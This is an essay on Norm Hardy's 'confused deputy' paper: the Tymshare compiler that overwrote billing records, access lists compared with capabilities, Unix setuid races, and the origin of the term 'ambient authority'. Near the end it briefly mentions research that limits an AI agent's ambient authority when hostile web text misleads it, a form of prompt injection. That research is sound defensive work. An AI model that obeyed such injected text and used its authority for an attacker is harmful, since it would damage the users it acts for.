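# Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" and the origin of the term "ambient authority"

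## What happened to the Tymshare compiler, and what did Hardy conclude?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses authority from one source for a purpose that belongs to another. Typically, a user asks a trusted program for something routine, and the program carries out the request using a permission the user never had. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page paper published in *Operating Systems Review* in October 1988. The paper describes a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records while doing just what its programmers had written it to do. Hardy blamed the way the operating system attached permissions to programs, not the compiler's code.

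Tymshare was a Californian company that sold timesharing. Its customers used a terminal, often a teletype, to connect over a telephone line to a large computer that Tymshare owned. The operating system, the program that runs the machine, switched among users so quickly that each seemed to have a computer to himself. By 1975, according to the Computer History Museum, Tymshare was handling about 450,000 sessions a month. Different customers' files were stored on the same disks. The system grouped these files into directories and needed a rule for which users and programs could read or overwrite which files.

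One common rule is the access list (also access control list, or ACL), which the system keeps with a resource, such as a file, to record who may use it and how. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives an example in which Bob and Carol may read a file and Alice may not. Under access lists, the file's list contains Bob and Carol. Anyone can ask for the file by name, and the operating system then looks up whoever is asking. The alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. Bob and Carol would each hold a capability for the file. Alice would not, and she could not create one from the file's name.

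Hardy spent much of his career building on capabilities, which others had invented in the 1960s. He had written physics programs at the Livermore laboratory, and he joined Tymshare in October 1967, according to a company timeline at the Computer History Museum (2016). At Tymshare he designed a capability-based operating system called GNOSIS, for "Great New Operating System in the Sky". McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984. According to the Computer History Museum's record of an interview with Ann Hardy (2016), a Tymshare vice president and Norm Hardy's former wife, she then took GNOSIS out of the company and founded Key Logic with money from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Key Logic turned GNOSIS into KeyKOS, a system for IBM and Amdahl mainframes. According to the family obituary, ForeverMissed's *His Life* (2019), both Hardys left Tymshare in 1985 with several co-workers, hoping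 to market the system better.

When Hardy published the paper, he was senior architect at a firm that sold the remedy he recommended. Four of the paper's five references concern KeyKOS, and its last paragraph advertises the system's patented facilities. This does little to weaken the main argument, since readers can follow the reasoning without relying on his word. It matters more for his side claims that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems and performed excellently, because he gives no figures for either.

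### The lost billing file

The compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions, was stored in a directory called SYSX, so its full name was (SYSX)FORT. A user started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could add the name of a file to receive optional debugging output.

Hardy and his colleagues changed the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The compiler wrote these statistics to a file in its own directory, (SYSX)STAT, and the file's name was fixed inside the compiler. The compiler needed permission to write there no matter who ran it, so they gave it what Tymshare's system called a home files license, which let a program write any file in the directory where it was stored.

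SYSX also held the billing information, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open the file for writing. The operating system granted the request because the compiler had home files license and the file was in the compiler's home directory. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing data, which were lost. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, though he later refers to a "crime".

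Hardy considers several ways the compiler could check a file's name before opening it, and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse any output file outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but Hardy objects that the name SYSX did not yet exist when somebody wrote the debugging code, so its author could not have included the check. This objection is weak on its own, because the people who later granted the license knew the name and could have added the check then. Hardy's better objection is that a ban would also stop users who have legitimate access to SYSX and might legitimately want output there. To tell these users from others, the compiler would need to find out what each user was allowed to write, which is the operating system's job.

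The remaining option is to have the compiler check for the single name (SYSX)BILL. But SYSX held other sensitive files, so the compiler would need a list of forbidden names, and someone would have to update the list and modify the compiler each time another such file was added. Whoever added the file would have to know that a compiler in the same directory accepted file names from users.

### Correct code that became wrong

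Hardy insists that the debugging code was correct when its author wrote it. At that time the compiler ran with the user's permissions, and the operating system refused to overwrite any file that the user had no right to overwrite, so the code could safely pass along any name. On Hardy's account, the code became wrong when he and his colleagues added the home files license for a different part of the program, even though nobody had changed the lines that did the damage.

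Hardy writes that to see the danger in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Even after finding them all, that person would not have known what to do about them, because of the trouble with name checks.

Hardy saw a second symptom in the operating system's rules for opening files. Under an invented rule, much simpler than Tymshare's, a program may write to a file if the file is in the directory of the invoker (the user or program that started the program), OR the file's owner has given the invoker permission, OR the program has home files license AND the file is in the program's home directory. The user's request for (SYSX)BILL fails the first two tests but passes the third, which is enough. This rule has three boolean operators (ANDs and ORs), while the real one had fourteen the last time Hardy wrote it out. He reports that every clause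 that let programs open files in some new class of situations created security problems in programs that had been secure, and every restriction broke other programs that had a legitimate need.

Hardy attributes both symptoms to the fact that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. A user who typed RUN (SYSX)FORT lent the compiler his own authority for the duration of the run. (Hardy notes that this arrangement also makes Trojan horses possible, since a malicious program receives the authority of whoever runs it.) The compiler's home files license supplied the rest. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep their authority separate.

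Hardy writes of what the compiler "intends", but it is perhaps clearer to speak of what its programmers intended. They meant the statistics code to rely on the license and the debugging code to rely on the user's permissions, but a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use. The operating system received a file name and accepted any authority that covered it. Tymshare later added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and choose between its two authorities. Hardy thought this a poor substitute for capabilities.

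### The story as others tell it

In Hardy's account, the compiler had a license to write STAT, and BILL happened to be in the same directory. The compiler had no billing duties. The incident is often retold in a simpler form that changes why the compiler could write to BILL. In the version Miller and colleagues give, the compiler has write access to BILL because its duties include storing billing information there, and it overwrites BILL when a user names it as the debugging file.

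Miller and colleagues, who thank Hardy for detailed comments on their paper, acknowledge in a footnote that they simplified the original, but say that for the confused deputy problem "the point is the same". They are right about the central point. If Tymshare had issued a narrower license that covered only STAT, a user could not have reached the billing file. But he could still have typed (SYSX)STAT as his debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten its own statistics. Hardy reminds anyone who wants to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too.

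In their shorter version, Miller and colleagues say that the problem does not come from the compiler using access that it should not have. That is true of the compiler they describe, but Tymshare's did use such access, since it never had any reason to write to BILL. Its license covered a whole directory when it needed only one file, and it also could not indicate which authority it was using. A skeptic could fairly say that if someone had put STAT in its own directory, the company would have risked only some usage statistics and kept its bills. The confusion would have remained, but much of the harm came from the breadth of the license.

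The University of Texas lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* depart further from Hardy's account. In the slides, the compiler also records each user's processor time in the billing file, but it initially writes debugging output to a fixed file in the user's directory. The vulnerability appears when the programmers add a feature that lets users choose the file, and a careful reviewer of that change might have caught it. At Tymshare, users could already choose the file safely, and the vulnerability appeared when somebody granted a permission for another purpose. Hardy's claim that correct code can become wrong without being edited depends on the permission coming after the feature.

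### How far the record supports him

Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story" and says that he has changed inessential details, but does not specify which. He does not name the machine or the operating system, but says the system's protection was much like that of Unix. The IT History Society lists several machines that Tymshare ran, each with its own software: the SDS 940 (on which the company started), the Sigma 7, the PDP-10 and IBM's 360 and 370. The paper appears to be the only account of the lost billing file, and the only source for the term "home files license".

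The setting is better documented. In technical notes for its users, Tymshare (1969) announced a new option, WRITE ACCESS, that let them write on files in other people's directories if the owner gave permission. This fits Hardy's reason for rejecting the first name check, which was that sending output to another directory was normal. According to the same notes, declaring a file public opened it to users in the same account who knew the owner's user name and the file's name. Knowing a file's name thus already helped users get access at Tymshare, which lends some support to Hardy's remark that a user "came to know" the name of the billing file. But the notes are about eight years older than the incident and may describe a different machine, so they make the story plausible without confirming it.

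GNOSIS is easier to document. Besides the museum and the obituary, the IT History Society lists it among the systems on Tymshare's IBM machines, and a tribute on ForeverMissed (2018) names Hardy as its chief architect. These sources do not establish that the lost billing file had anything to do with GNOSIS. Hardy writes that he had thought capabilities "neat and tidy" and that this occasion convinced him they were necessary, but he does not mention GNOSIS in the paper or say whether work on it had already begun. This hardly matters for the argument, because a system with those rules would let the user overwrite the file even if every name in the story were invented.

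Hardy revised the text in 1994. The new version tells the same story, again as a nearly true one, but omits the Key Logic byline and writes the file names in Unix style (/SYSX/FORT instead of (SYSX)FORT). It places the events in about 1977, which agrees with the 1988 version's "about eleven years ago". Neither version contains the phrase "ambient authority". The one substantial addition is a moral that programs must be aware of where their authority comes from and must cite the source whenever they use it. In 1988 Hardy went more or less directly from the compiler's problem to capabilities as the solution. The moral states a requirement that one could try to meet in other ways, and Hardy then asks, rhetorically, what better way there could be than a capability.

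## Why do access lists allow the error, and what do capabilities change?

Most operating systems decide whether to allow a write by checking who is asking. Habitat Chronicles (2017) gives the example of a person saving a document in Word. The system confirms that this person may write to the file and lets Word go ahead, but it cannot tell whether the person asked for this particular write. Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, a mailing-list thread on cryptography and security, traces this approach to early timesharing systems, whose designers assumed that users ran code they had written themselves and therefore trusted. Under that assumption, a program's requests are its user's requests, which was not true of Tymshare's compiler because it acted for two parties.

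### Hardy's exercise

In his paper, Hardy asks readers to show, as an exercise, that access lists do not solve the compiler's problem. He gives no answer, so the following reasoning is not his.

Suppose Tymshare drops the home files license and gives each file its own access list. The compiler is on the list for STAT but not for BILL, and the user is on neither. The first two rows of the table show who may write to each file. The last two show what happens, under two possible rules, when this user runs the compiler and it tries to write to each file.

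| | STAT | BILL | The user's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| User may write | no | no | yes |
| Compiler may write | yes | no | no |
| Result if either permission is enough | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Result if both must have permission | refused | refused | refused |

BILL is now safe under both rules, but STAT is still a problem. If either permission is enough, a user can type (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler's own place on the list lets the debugging output overwrite the statistics. If both must have permission, that attack fails, but so does the compiler's ordinary attempt to save its statistics. Adding the user to the list for STAT would let the compiler save them again. It would also let the user overwrite them directly, with no need for the compiler. (The "both" rule also stops the compiler from writing the user's output file, though adding the compiler to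 the lists for users' files would cure that.)

A more elaborate rule would not help. The compiler requests write access to STAT both when it saves statistics and when a user has typed STAT as the debugging file. The user, program, file and operation are the same in both cases, so any rule that depends only on those four things must give the same answer. Tymshare needs to allow the first write and refuse the second. To make that possible, the request has to specify which authority the programmers meant the compiler to use, and access lists don't contain that information.

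Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, writes in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a thread Miller started in 2026, that the principle of least privilege (giving a program only the permissions it needs) has nothing to do with confused deputies. This is slightly too strong, because the narrower list did protect BILL, but he is right that least privilege doesn't remove the confusion.

Designers have built real systems around the "both" rule. Java used stack inspection, which *Beyond stack inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes as a check that all the code responsible for a sensitive action has sufficient authorization. The "stack" is the computer's record of which pieces of code are waiting for others to finish. Applied strictly, the rule would stop trusted library code from doing its own work whenever untrusted code had called it, just as it stops the compiler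 from saving statistics. Java's designers dealt with this, as *Securing Java* explains, by having code explicitly enable a privilege before using it, so they too needed the program to state its intent.

Pistoia and colleagues note that the method could also miss untrusted code that influenced a sensitive action and then finished, because that code was no longer on the stack when the check took place. Pressler (2021) of Oracle concluded in *JEP411*, after twenty-five years' experience, that programmers found the mechanism hard to get right. Many avoided it, and others used it incorrectly and believed themselves protected.

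*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) nonetheless proposes the rule again, this time for AI agents. An agent would have only the authority that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. This would block the attack on STAT, but an agent that had to keep records where its users could not write would presumably need an exception, as the compiler does.

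### Switching hats

Tymshare's "switch hats" call let the compiler use its own license when writing statistics and the invoker's authority when writing debugging output. If a user then named (SYSX)STAT or (SYSX)BILL as the debugging file, the operating system would check only the user's authority and refuse the write.

The call blocks the attack, but Hardy objected that it did not extend to similar cases. Some of Tymshare's applications, which he does not name, soon needed more than two authorities. Programs also had authority over things other than files, under separate mechanisms, and he saw no obvious way to generalize the call to cover them. The changes were spread across the operating system and made it more complicated. One could add that the call works only if programmers remember to switch authorities every time.

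Unix has a similar but longer history. Its counterpart to the home files license is the setuid bit, a mark on a program file that makes it run with the permissions of the file's owner instead of the invoker's. Dennis Ritchie invented it, and Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on it in 1973, according to Chen, Wagner and Dean's *Setuid Demystified* (2002). A running program carries a "real" user ID, which identifies the invoker, and an "effective" user ID, which the system uses for most access decisions. Tymshare's system combined the program's authority with the invoker's, but Unix replaced the invoker's authority with the file owner's. Torek recalls in *UIDs* (1995) that a setuid program on early Unix could reach only the files that its effective user could reach, and could not temporarily give up its special privileges.

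This was particularly dangerous when the owner was the superuser, who may access every file. A user could ask such a program to read or write a file, and the system would never refuse. The designers therefore added a call named access(), which tells a program whether the real user may use a given file. With this kind of check, which Hardy's compiler lacked, a program doesn't have to work out the user's permissions from the file's name.

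The answer from access() can be out of date by the time the program acts on it. Suppose a user gives a privileged program the name of a harmless file. The program calls access() and learns that the user may write there. Before the program opens the file, the user replaces it with a link of the same name that points to a protected file. The program then opens the protected file with its own authority. Bishop and Michael Dilger report in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996) that several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw when they logged a session to a file. Programmers already knew of the problem when Hardy's paper came out. In an April 1988 Usenet discussion, *Writing to A NON-Existing File in "C"*, a contributor tried several sequences of checks and found that a well-timed switch could beat them.

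Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no portable, deterministic fix for the race exists unless the system calls change, and proposed a probabilistic defense instead. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a paper with the same main title, broke both that defense and a stronger randomized version, and concluded that privileged programs must never use access(). Debian's copy of the Linux manual now warns against checking first and opening afterwards. It suggests that the program temporarily switch its effective user ID to the real one and then open the file, which is the same repair Tymshare used.

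The Unix version of such a repair has practical problems. In the form Torek describes, the program swaps its two IDs, opens the file and swaps them back, which takes three system calls. Torek calls this cumbersome, and also "modal", because the change applies to everything the program does until it changes back. If an interruption causes another part of the program to run between the swaps, that part runs with the wrong authority. The calls also behave differently on different systems. Chen and colleagues found that when a program without superuser privileges successfully used the setuid() call, FreeBSD changed all of its user IDs, whereas Linux and Solaris changed only the effective one. On Linux or Solaris, a programmer who meant to give up a privilege permanently might therefore have given it up only temporarily.

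Torek would have preferred to abolish setuid programs and have separate "agents" act for other users, as the operating system Plan 9 did, but he thought this infeasible for Unix because setuid was too deeply embedded in its history. At Tymshare, it might have meant a small program whose only job was to write to STAT. The compiler would have run on the user's authority alone and sent its statistics to that program, so each program would have acted on only one party's authority. This seems a reasonable solution that keeps access lists, though the small program would need some way to tell the compiler's statistics from false ones sent by a user.

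### The same job with capabilities

Hardy's solution removes the step in which the compiler turns a name into a file. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT, which it uses to save statistics. A user who runs the compiler passes it a capability for the place where the debugging output should go, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output.

Ninghui Li's lecture slides for a 2005 Purdue University course, *Capability-Based Systems*, illustrate this with numbered slots. Slot 1 holds the compiler's capability for STAT, slot 2 holds its capability for BILL, and slot 3 holds the capability for the user's output file. BILL is included because in the slides' version of the story the compiler also does billing. The user has no capability for STAT or BILL, so he cannot put either in slot 3, even by typing its name.

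The two requests that were identical in the exercise now differ, because one uses slot 1 and the other uses slot 3. When the program uses a slot, it selects both the file and the authority to use on it. Habitat Chronicles quotes Hardy's slogan, "don't separate designation from authority", where designation means saying which resource is meant. Capabilities also resolve his complaints about switching hats, because a program can hold as many capabilities as it needs, a capability can refer to something other than a file, and the program can't be left in the wrong mode. A programmer can still use the wrong slot by mistake, but a user can no longer cause that mistake by choosing a particular file name.

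A capability system still has file names. Hardy notes that KeyKOS had directories, which worked through capabilities. The lookup of the output file's name happens on the user's side, with the user's own access, before the compiler gets involved.

Hardy does not explain how the compiler gets permission to read the program it compiles, as Karp pointed out in the 2026 thread. Matt Rice replied that this is awkward for compilers because their input files often refer to other input files by name. One could give the compiler a capability for a directory of source files, but it would still have to look up files by name inside that directory.

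Ordinary Unix already contains something close to Hardy's solution. When a program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a small number that stands for that open file and for what the program may do with it. Another program cannot get at the file by guessing the number; it must inherit the descriptor or receive it from a program that has it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two commands that copy a file. The first is:

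`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

Here the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes two names to the program cp, and cp opens the files. Since the user might type any names, cp must be able to open every file that the user can. The second command is:

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

This time the shell opens both files and passes two descriptors to the program cat, which copies from one to the other. Under Unix, cat still runs with all the user's permissions, though it needs only the two descriptors. Miller and Shapiro find it ironic that only the first style, based on names and user accounts, is usually called access control. They would abolish that style, and regard this as a bigger change than any improvement to descriptors. FreeBSD has offered something similar for individual programs since version 9.0, which lets a program enter a mode where it loses its user's permissions but keeps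 the descriptors it already has.

The University of Texas slides apply the same method to the compiler. A small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which writes to the file without using its name. If the launcher has only the user's permissions, it cannot open the billing file when asked to.

The comparison of cp and cat also shows a weakness in switching hats. While a compiler wears the invoker's hat to write one file, it can write to any file that the invoker can. Karp (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, describes the same problem in services that call one another. If Alice asks Bob's service to use Carol's, Bob could identify himself to Carol as Alice, but he would then have far more authority than the task requires. A capability for Carol's service would give him only the authority Alice meant to give.

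Miller and Shapiro separate permission from authority more strictly than Hardy does. They define permission as what a program may do to a resource directly, while authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. An access list records only permission. In the Tymshare case, the user had no permission to write to the billing file, but he did have authority to overwrite it through the compiler.

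### More than two parties

Tyler Close generalized the compiler's problem in *ACLs Don't* (2009), a technical report from HP Laboratories. The report argues that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals (people or programs that can hold permissions) interact, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. At Tymshare, the user told the compiler which file to write, and the compiler passed the file's name to the operating system without indicating that it had come from the user.

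Close's main examples come from the web. One is clickjacking, in which a hostile page tricks a visitor into clicking on part of another site. The other is cross-site request forgery. Suppose a woman has logged in to her bank and then opens a hostile page in the same browser. The page specifies a transfer and makes the browser send the request to the bank. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that identifies her, so the request carries her authority to move her money, and the bank cannot tell it from one she made herself.

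An obvious repair is for the browser to tell the bank which site's page caused the request. Close argued in a 2009 exchange on a web-standards mailing list that this only moves the problem. In his example, a photo site and a printing site both keep files at a storage site. The printing site sends the photo site a file identifier, which the photo site includes in a request to the storage site. If the identifier is for one of the photo site's own files, the storage site accepts the request because it came from the photo site, which is allowed to use that file. His correspondent replied that the photo site had simply trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. The identifier was well formed and referred to a file that the photo site was allowed to use, so the photo site was in much the same position as the compiler when it received the name of the billing file.

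Close's claim holds for systems that decide access by who sent the latest message. It is less clearly true of access lists with added mechanisms. Switching hats kept Tymshare's existing permissions and supplied the missing information, at least for two authorities, and a defender of access lists could call that an extension of the model. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected *ACLs don't*, the paper that makes the claim.

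### Objections and replies

In the 2015 thread, Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, compares capability systems that have every convenient extension with access lists in their simplest form. He recalled that the operating system VMS could combine a file's own list with others, including one associated with the running program. Frantz denied that the paper adds anything to the capability model it defends. The VMS feature would not have helped with the compiler's problem, at least, because the same program makes both requests.

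Leichter also accused the paper of choosing examples that suit capabilities, and offered one that does not: a file that only people who work in Area 51 should be able to open. When someone tries to open the file, a system with access lists can check whether he works there. With capabilities, someone would apparently have to hand them out and take them back whenever the staff changes. Ben Laurie answered that a capability system would normally use a "powerbox", a program that holds the capabilities and decides on each request whether to grant access. Frantz described how KeyKOS could attach a similar test to each file, and could cut off access to an open file when a person's status changed.

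Leichter thought this was no longer a capability system in any sense he recognized, because the real decision was now in code that somebody else had to write. Frantz replied that access lists also need somebody to write the same test, and that he had only meant to show that capabilities can support access lists. Both seem right. The example shows that some policies are naturally expressed as lists of people or tests applied to them, however the policies are enforced. It does not affect the compiler's problem, which is that a program uses the wrong authority.

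Leichter argued that the confused deputy rests on a "timing ambiguity" about which object an access list applies to, like the ambiguity about who is working in Area 51 at a given time. Laurie rejected this, and the exercise supports him, because the two requests for STAT are indistinguishable even if nothing changes between them. Timing does matter in the Unix race between checking and opening, but that is a separate fault in one attempted repair.

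Leichter's more persuasive point was that something like access lists is usually better for showing a policy to the users who set it, although he had found capabilities the most natural way to build access control in object-oriented programs. Peter Gutmann agreed that access lists express most of what users want, such as keeping pay details within the payroll department. Frantz attributed the dominance of access lists to the cost of replacing existing systems, and another contributor to *Do capabilities work?* added that capabilities are extremely hard to add to a system designed without them. These explanations are compatible, and none includes a claim that access lists solve Hardy's exercise.

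Li accepts in his slides that capabilities can resolve the compiler's problem, but he raises a related doubt about how one user would share files with another. He calls it unclear whether capability systems can handle settled sharing between people. Frantz offers a partial answer with Dropbox, where a user can send someone an unguessable web address that lets them read a file without logging in. The address works much like a capability because it both identifies the file and gives access to it, and such links are widely used. But the recipient can forward the link, and an access list would make it easier for the owner to check exactly who can read the file.

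## Where does the term "ambient authority" come from, and what does it mean?

Hardy didn't use the term "ambient authority" in his 1988 paper. Later advocates of capabilities introduced it, and it isn't clear which of them used it first.

### Early uses

The distinction behind the term is older than the term. In a discussion of how to run programs from the web safely, *Web security (was Please UNLOCK the power of Java)*, Hopwood (1995) distinguished access "by name" from access "by capability" and pointed out that any program can make up a name.

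Much of the later debate took place on e-lang, a mailing list for the capability-based programming language E. By February 2001, its members had argued about capabilities and access lists for so long that Stiegler (2001) wrote *Statements of Consensus* to list the points they no longer disputed.

The earliest surviving use of the term is probably in Wood's *Designing Capability-Based Applications For The Web*, a student paper for a security certificate. The paper is undated, but the latest source it cites is private correspondence with Stiegler in March 2002. Wood defines ambient authority as authority "determined by group membership, user id or other environmental information", and writes that systems relying on it are vulnerable to Hardy's problem.

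Wood also writes of "ambient Capabilities", which everyone holds from the start, as everyone with working lungs has a capability to the oxygen in the air. These are ambient because of how they are acquired, but a program still has to use them deliberately, whereas permissions based on a user ID apply automatically. Later definitions of ambient authority differ in much the same way, over whether "ambient" describes how authority is acquired or how it is used.

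On 5 December 2002, Dean Tribble posted to e-lang in a thread whose title began with the name of *Capability Myths Demolished* and ended in "ambient authority revisited". The paper was evidently already circulating in draft, and the members had presumably discussed ambient authority before.

In March 2003 the term came up on python-dev, a mailing list for Python's developers, during a discussion of how to run untrusted code. In *Re: Capabilities*, Zooko argued that a safe standard library must leave no ambient authority, which he defined as authority that an object (a unit of a running program) receives "even if its creator has given it no references". Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, replied on 9 March that he would need an example, and asked whether this was like setuid in Unix. The two are partly alike, because a setuid program gets its owner's permissions even if whoever starts it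 passes it nothing.

Zooko gave the example of a tic-tac-toe game that writes to a file. If the programmer gives the game only the file's name, somebody must also write a policy that allows games to use that file. Opening the file and passing it to the game sets the policy in the same step. Jeremy Hylton objected that everyone who wrote library code would then have to understand capabilities and apply them correctly, which would leave more code to audit.

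Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) credits Miller and Tribble with coining the term but cites no source. Both are plausible candidates, since Tribble posted in the 2002 thread and Miller was an author of the paper under discussion. But the word "revisited" points to earlier conversations, and no document establishes who started them.

### The access matrix

Miller, Yee and Shapiro gave the term its fullest early treatment, but the USENIX Security conference rejected their paper. Miller (2003) reported the rejection to another mailing list in *Notice of New Thread* and invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince".

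They were arguing against a common belief that access lists and capabilities are the same information stored in two ways. The belief comes from the access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. Miller and colleagues give this example:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | nothing |
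| Bob | read | nothing | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access list is a column of this table, stored with the file, and a subject's capability list is a row, stored with the subject. The two systems look equivalent because the rows and columns contain the same entries. The authors add that David Wagner, a computer scientist, agreed to be named as someone who believed roughly this until one of them persuaded him otherwise.

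They reply that the matrix shows who may do what at one moment, but not how the entries change. Lampson did propose rules for changing them, but most people remember only the matrix. In practice, access lists usually let whoever controls a file change its permissions, whereas with capabilities each subject manages the ones it holds.

The matrix also leaves out how a program refers to a file. Entries in an access list refer to users rather than files, so users need a separate set of names for files. An entry in a row of the matrix can refer to the file itself, so it can serve as both the file's name and the permission to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority". No access-list system can have it, because a user can always name a file he isn't allowed to use, as the Tymshare user did with (SYSX)BILL. A system that stores permissions by row may or may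 not have it.

This leaves the equivalence intact in a narrow sense, because one can still translate a fixed set of rows into columns and back. But it shows that the narrow equivalence omits what went wrong at Tymshare, because a legitimate write to STAT and a misdirected one rely on the same cell of the matrix, however the system stores the matrix.

### Authority "exercised, but not selected"

Miller and colleagues first use the term in the paper when they compare two common pictures of capabilities. In one, a program has a row of permissions. In the other, it carries keys and must choose a key and a lock to get through a door. Only the second picture requires the program to choose which authority to use. They define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the user may be a program.

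They illustrate this with a world that has doors but no keys, where a door opens by magic for anyone it deems worthy. Their practical example is open(), the Unix function that opens a file. A program passes it the file's name and the kind of access requested, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting any credentials. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of MIT lecture notes, defines the term more plainly as privileges that a process uses automatically, and adds web cookies to the examples.

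This definition also covers mechanisms other than access lists. "POSIX capabilities", a Unix mechanism, attaches permissions to running programs. One of these permissions, CAP_CHOWN, lets a program change the ownership of any file on the system. Miller and colleagues classify this authority as ambient, despite the mechanism's name, because the program doesn't select it when making a request.

They arrive at the term by reasoning from Hardy's compiler. A program that cannot identify the authorities it is using cannot connect each one with a purpose, so it cannot safely use an authority on someone else's behalf. In their simplified version of the story, the compiler also does the billing. Without ambient authority, it could hold one key to BILL for billing and accept a separate key from the user for debugging output. They call the requirement to choose which authority to use "No Ambient Authority".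 The table gives their assessment of four models, with the two properties restated as questions. They use "object capabilities" to mean the kind found in KeyKOS and most other capability systems, where a capability is a reference to an object.

| Model | Does naming a resource always convey authority over it? | Must a program select the authority it uses? | Confused deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists | no | no | danger |
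| Capabilities as rows | unspecified | no | danger |
| Capabilities as keys | no | yes | better |
| Object capabilities | yes | yes | best |

Miller and colleagues argue that a "yes" to the question about naming guarantees a "yes" to the question about selection. Every request has to name a resource, so if a name always comes with authority, a program that names a resource also selects an authority to use on it. This argument assumes, without saying so, that the system consults no other authority. Suppose a program presents a capability for reading a file, and the system also lets it write because of the account it runs under. The name came with authority to read, but the program never selected the authority to write.

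The converse does not hold, because a person with a key ring must select a key but can still point to a door without having its key.

Because of that gap, removing ambient authority helps but is not enough. Suppose the compiler holds a key to STAT, and a user types (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file without supplying a key. A careful programmer would have the compiler use only keys that came from the user, but a careless one might have it try every key it held until one worked, and the compiler would then overwrite the statistics. Tymshare's operating system did much the same for the compiler when it accepted any authority that covered a request.

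Miller and colleagues recommend that a program label each key with its purpose on receiving it. This works only if the program knows why it received the key, so keys added to the ring without the program's knowledge are a problem. With object capabilities, the key arrives as part of a request, and the program can tell from the request what the key is for.

Their table also describes the confused deputy problem as "hopeless" without the requirement to select. Tymshare's "switch hats" call blocked the attack while keeping file names and permissions as they were. This fits the table because a program that switches hats does select authority, although it selects a large bundle at once. Ambient authority therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

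### Testing the definitions

Later reference works define a program as using ambient authority if it can carry out a permitted action merely by naming the operation and the things involved. A "name" here is any reference that carries no permission itself and that any program could use.

A program that writes to a log file might reach the file in several ways. The table shows which of these give the program ambient authority over the file under each definition.

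| How the program reaches the file | Not selected (Miller and colleagues) | Not given by the creator (Zooko) | Needs only a name (reference works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calls an open function available to all code | yes | yes | yes |
| It calls an open function that its creator passed to it | yes, for the particular file | no | yes |
| Its creator opened the file and passed it on | no | no | no |
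| It inherited the open file by default | no | arguably | no |

A contributor to *Capabilities*, another python-dev thread, suggested that "open" could itself be a capability. If whoever installs Hardy's compiler hands it an open function that accepts any file name and applies both the home files license and the user's permissions, nothing is ambient in Zooko's sense, because the creator supplied the reference. But a user can still destroy the billing data by typing (SYSX)BILL. Zooko was describing how to design a library, though, and he also wanted dangerous tools kept apart from common ones, which would rule out such a powerful function. His definition is useful for asking what untrusted code can reach. For the confused deputy, the definition by Miller and colleagues is more useful, because it concerns the choice that the compiler could not make.

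Inherited files divide the definitions in a different way. By default, a new Unix program inherits its parent's open files. To write to one, the program must still specify the file's descriptor, so it selects the authority it uses, and a name alone isn't enough. It is less clear whether the program's creator "gave" it the file if nobody meant to pass it on.

The definitions also conflicted in a 2009 dispute about a real system, the Codezero kernel. Balban (2009), in *Re: Codezero v0.2 Capabilities*, quoted the naming definition and argued that it did not fit Codezero, because the kernel kept designation and authorization together in one structure and checked that structure at each operation. Mason had replied in the same thread that this depended on the level of abstraction, since a single process could still exercise all of its authority in error. Both could be right, because keeping a permission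 and a designation in the same record does not by itself make a program choose that record.

Programs still need files and networks after a designer removes ambient authority. Frantz explained in the 2015 thread that E passes these powers to the program's main entry point, so a user can keep a program off the network by starting it without that capability. Pony's *derived authority*, part of a programming tutorial, describes a similar arrangement. The main part of a Pony program receives a token called AmbientAuth, which represents everything the operating system lets the program do, and code that writes to disk must receive a suitable token or the program will not compile. Despite its name, the token is no longer ambient inside the program under any of the three definitions. The Rust package *ambient-authority* leaves ambient authority in place but has programmers mark each function that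 uses it, so that a reviewer can find every call by searching.

Some recent writers use the term more loosely, to mean authority that is too broad. Semgrep describes it as "broad" access based on names, and *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) proposes restricting "the agent's ambient authority" to limit the damage when hostile text misleads an AI agent that operates a web browser. Excessive authority and ambient authority often occur together, but they are different faults. An access list that lets the compiler write only to STAT gives it narrow authority that is still ambient. Pony's token grants very broad authority, but that authority isn't ambient because a program has to select the token.

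## Do capabilities prevent every confused deputy, including an AI agent?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a confused deputy, and people who have worked on capabilities for decades still disagree about some cases.

### What counts as a confused deputy?

In March 2026, Miller started a thread on cap-talk, a mailing list about capabilities. Karp replied with a definition he finds most people understand: a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". Tymshare's compiler fits this definition because it used its license on a file the user had named.

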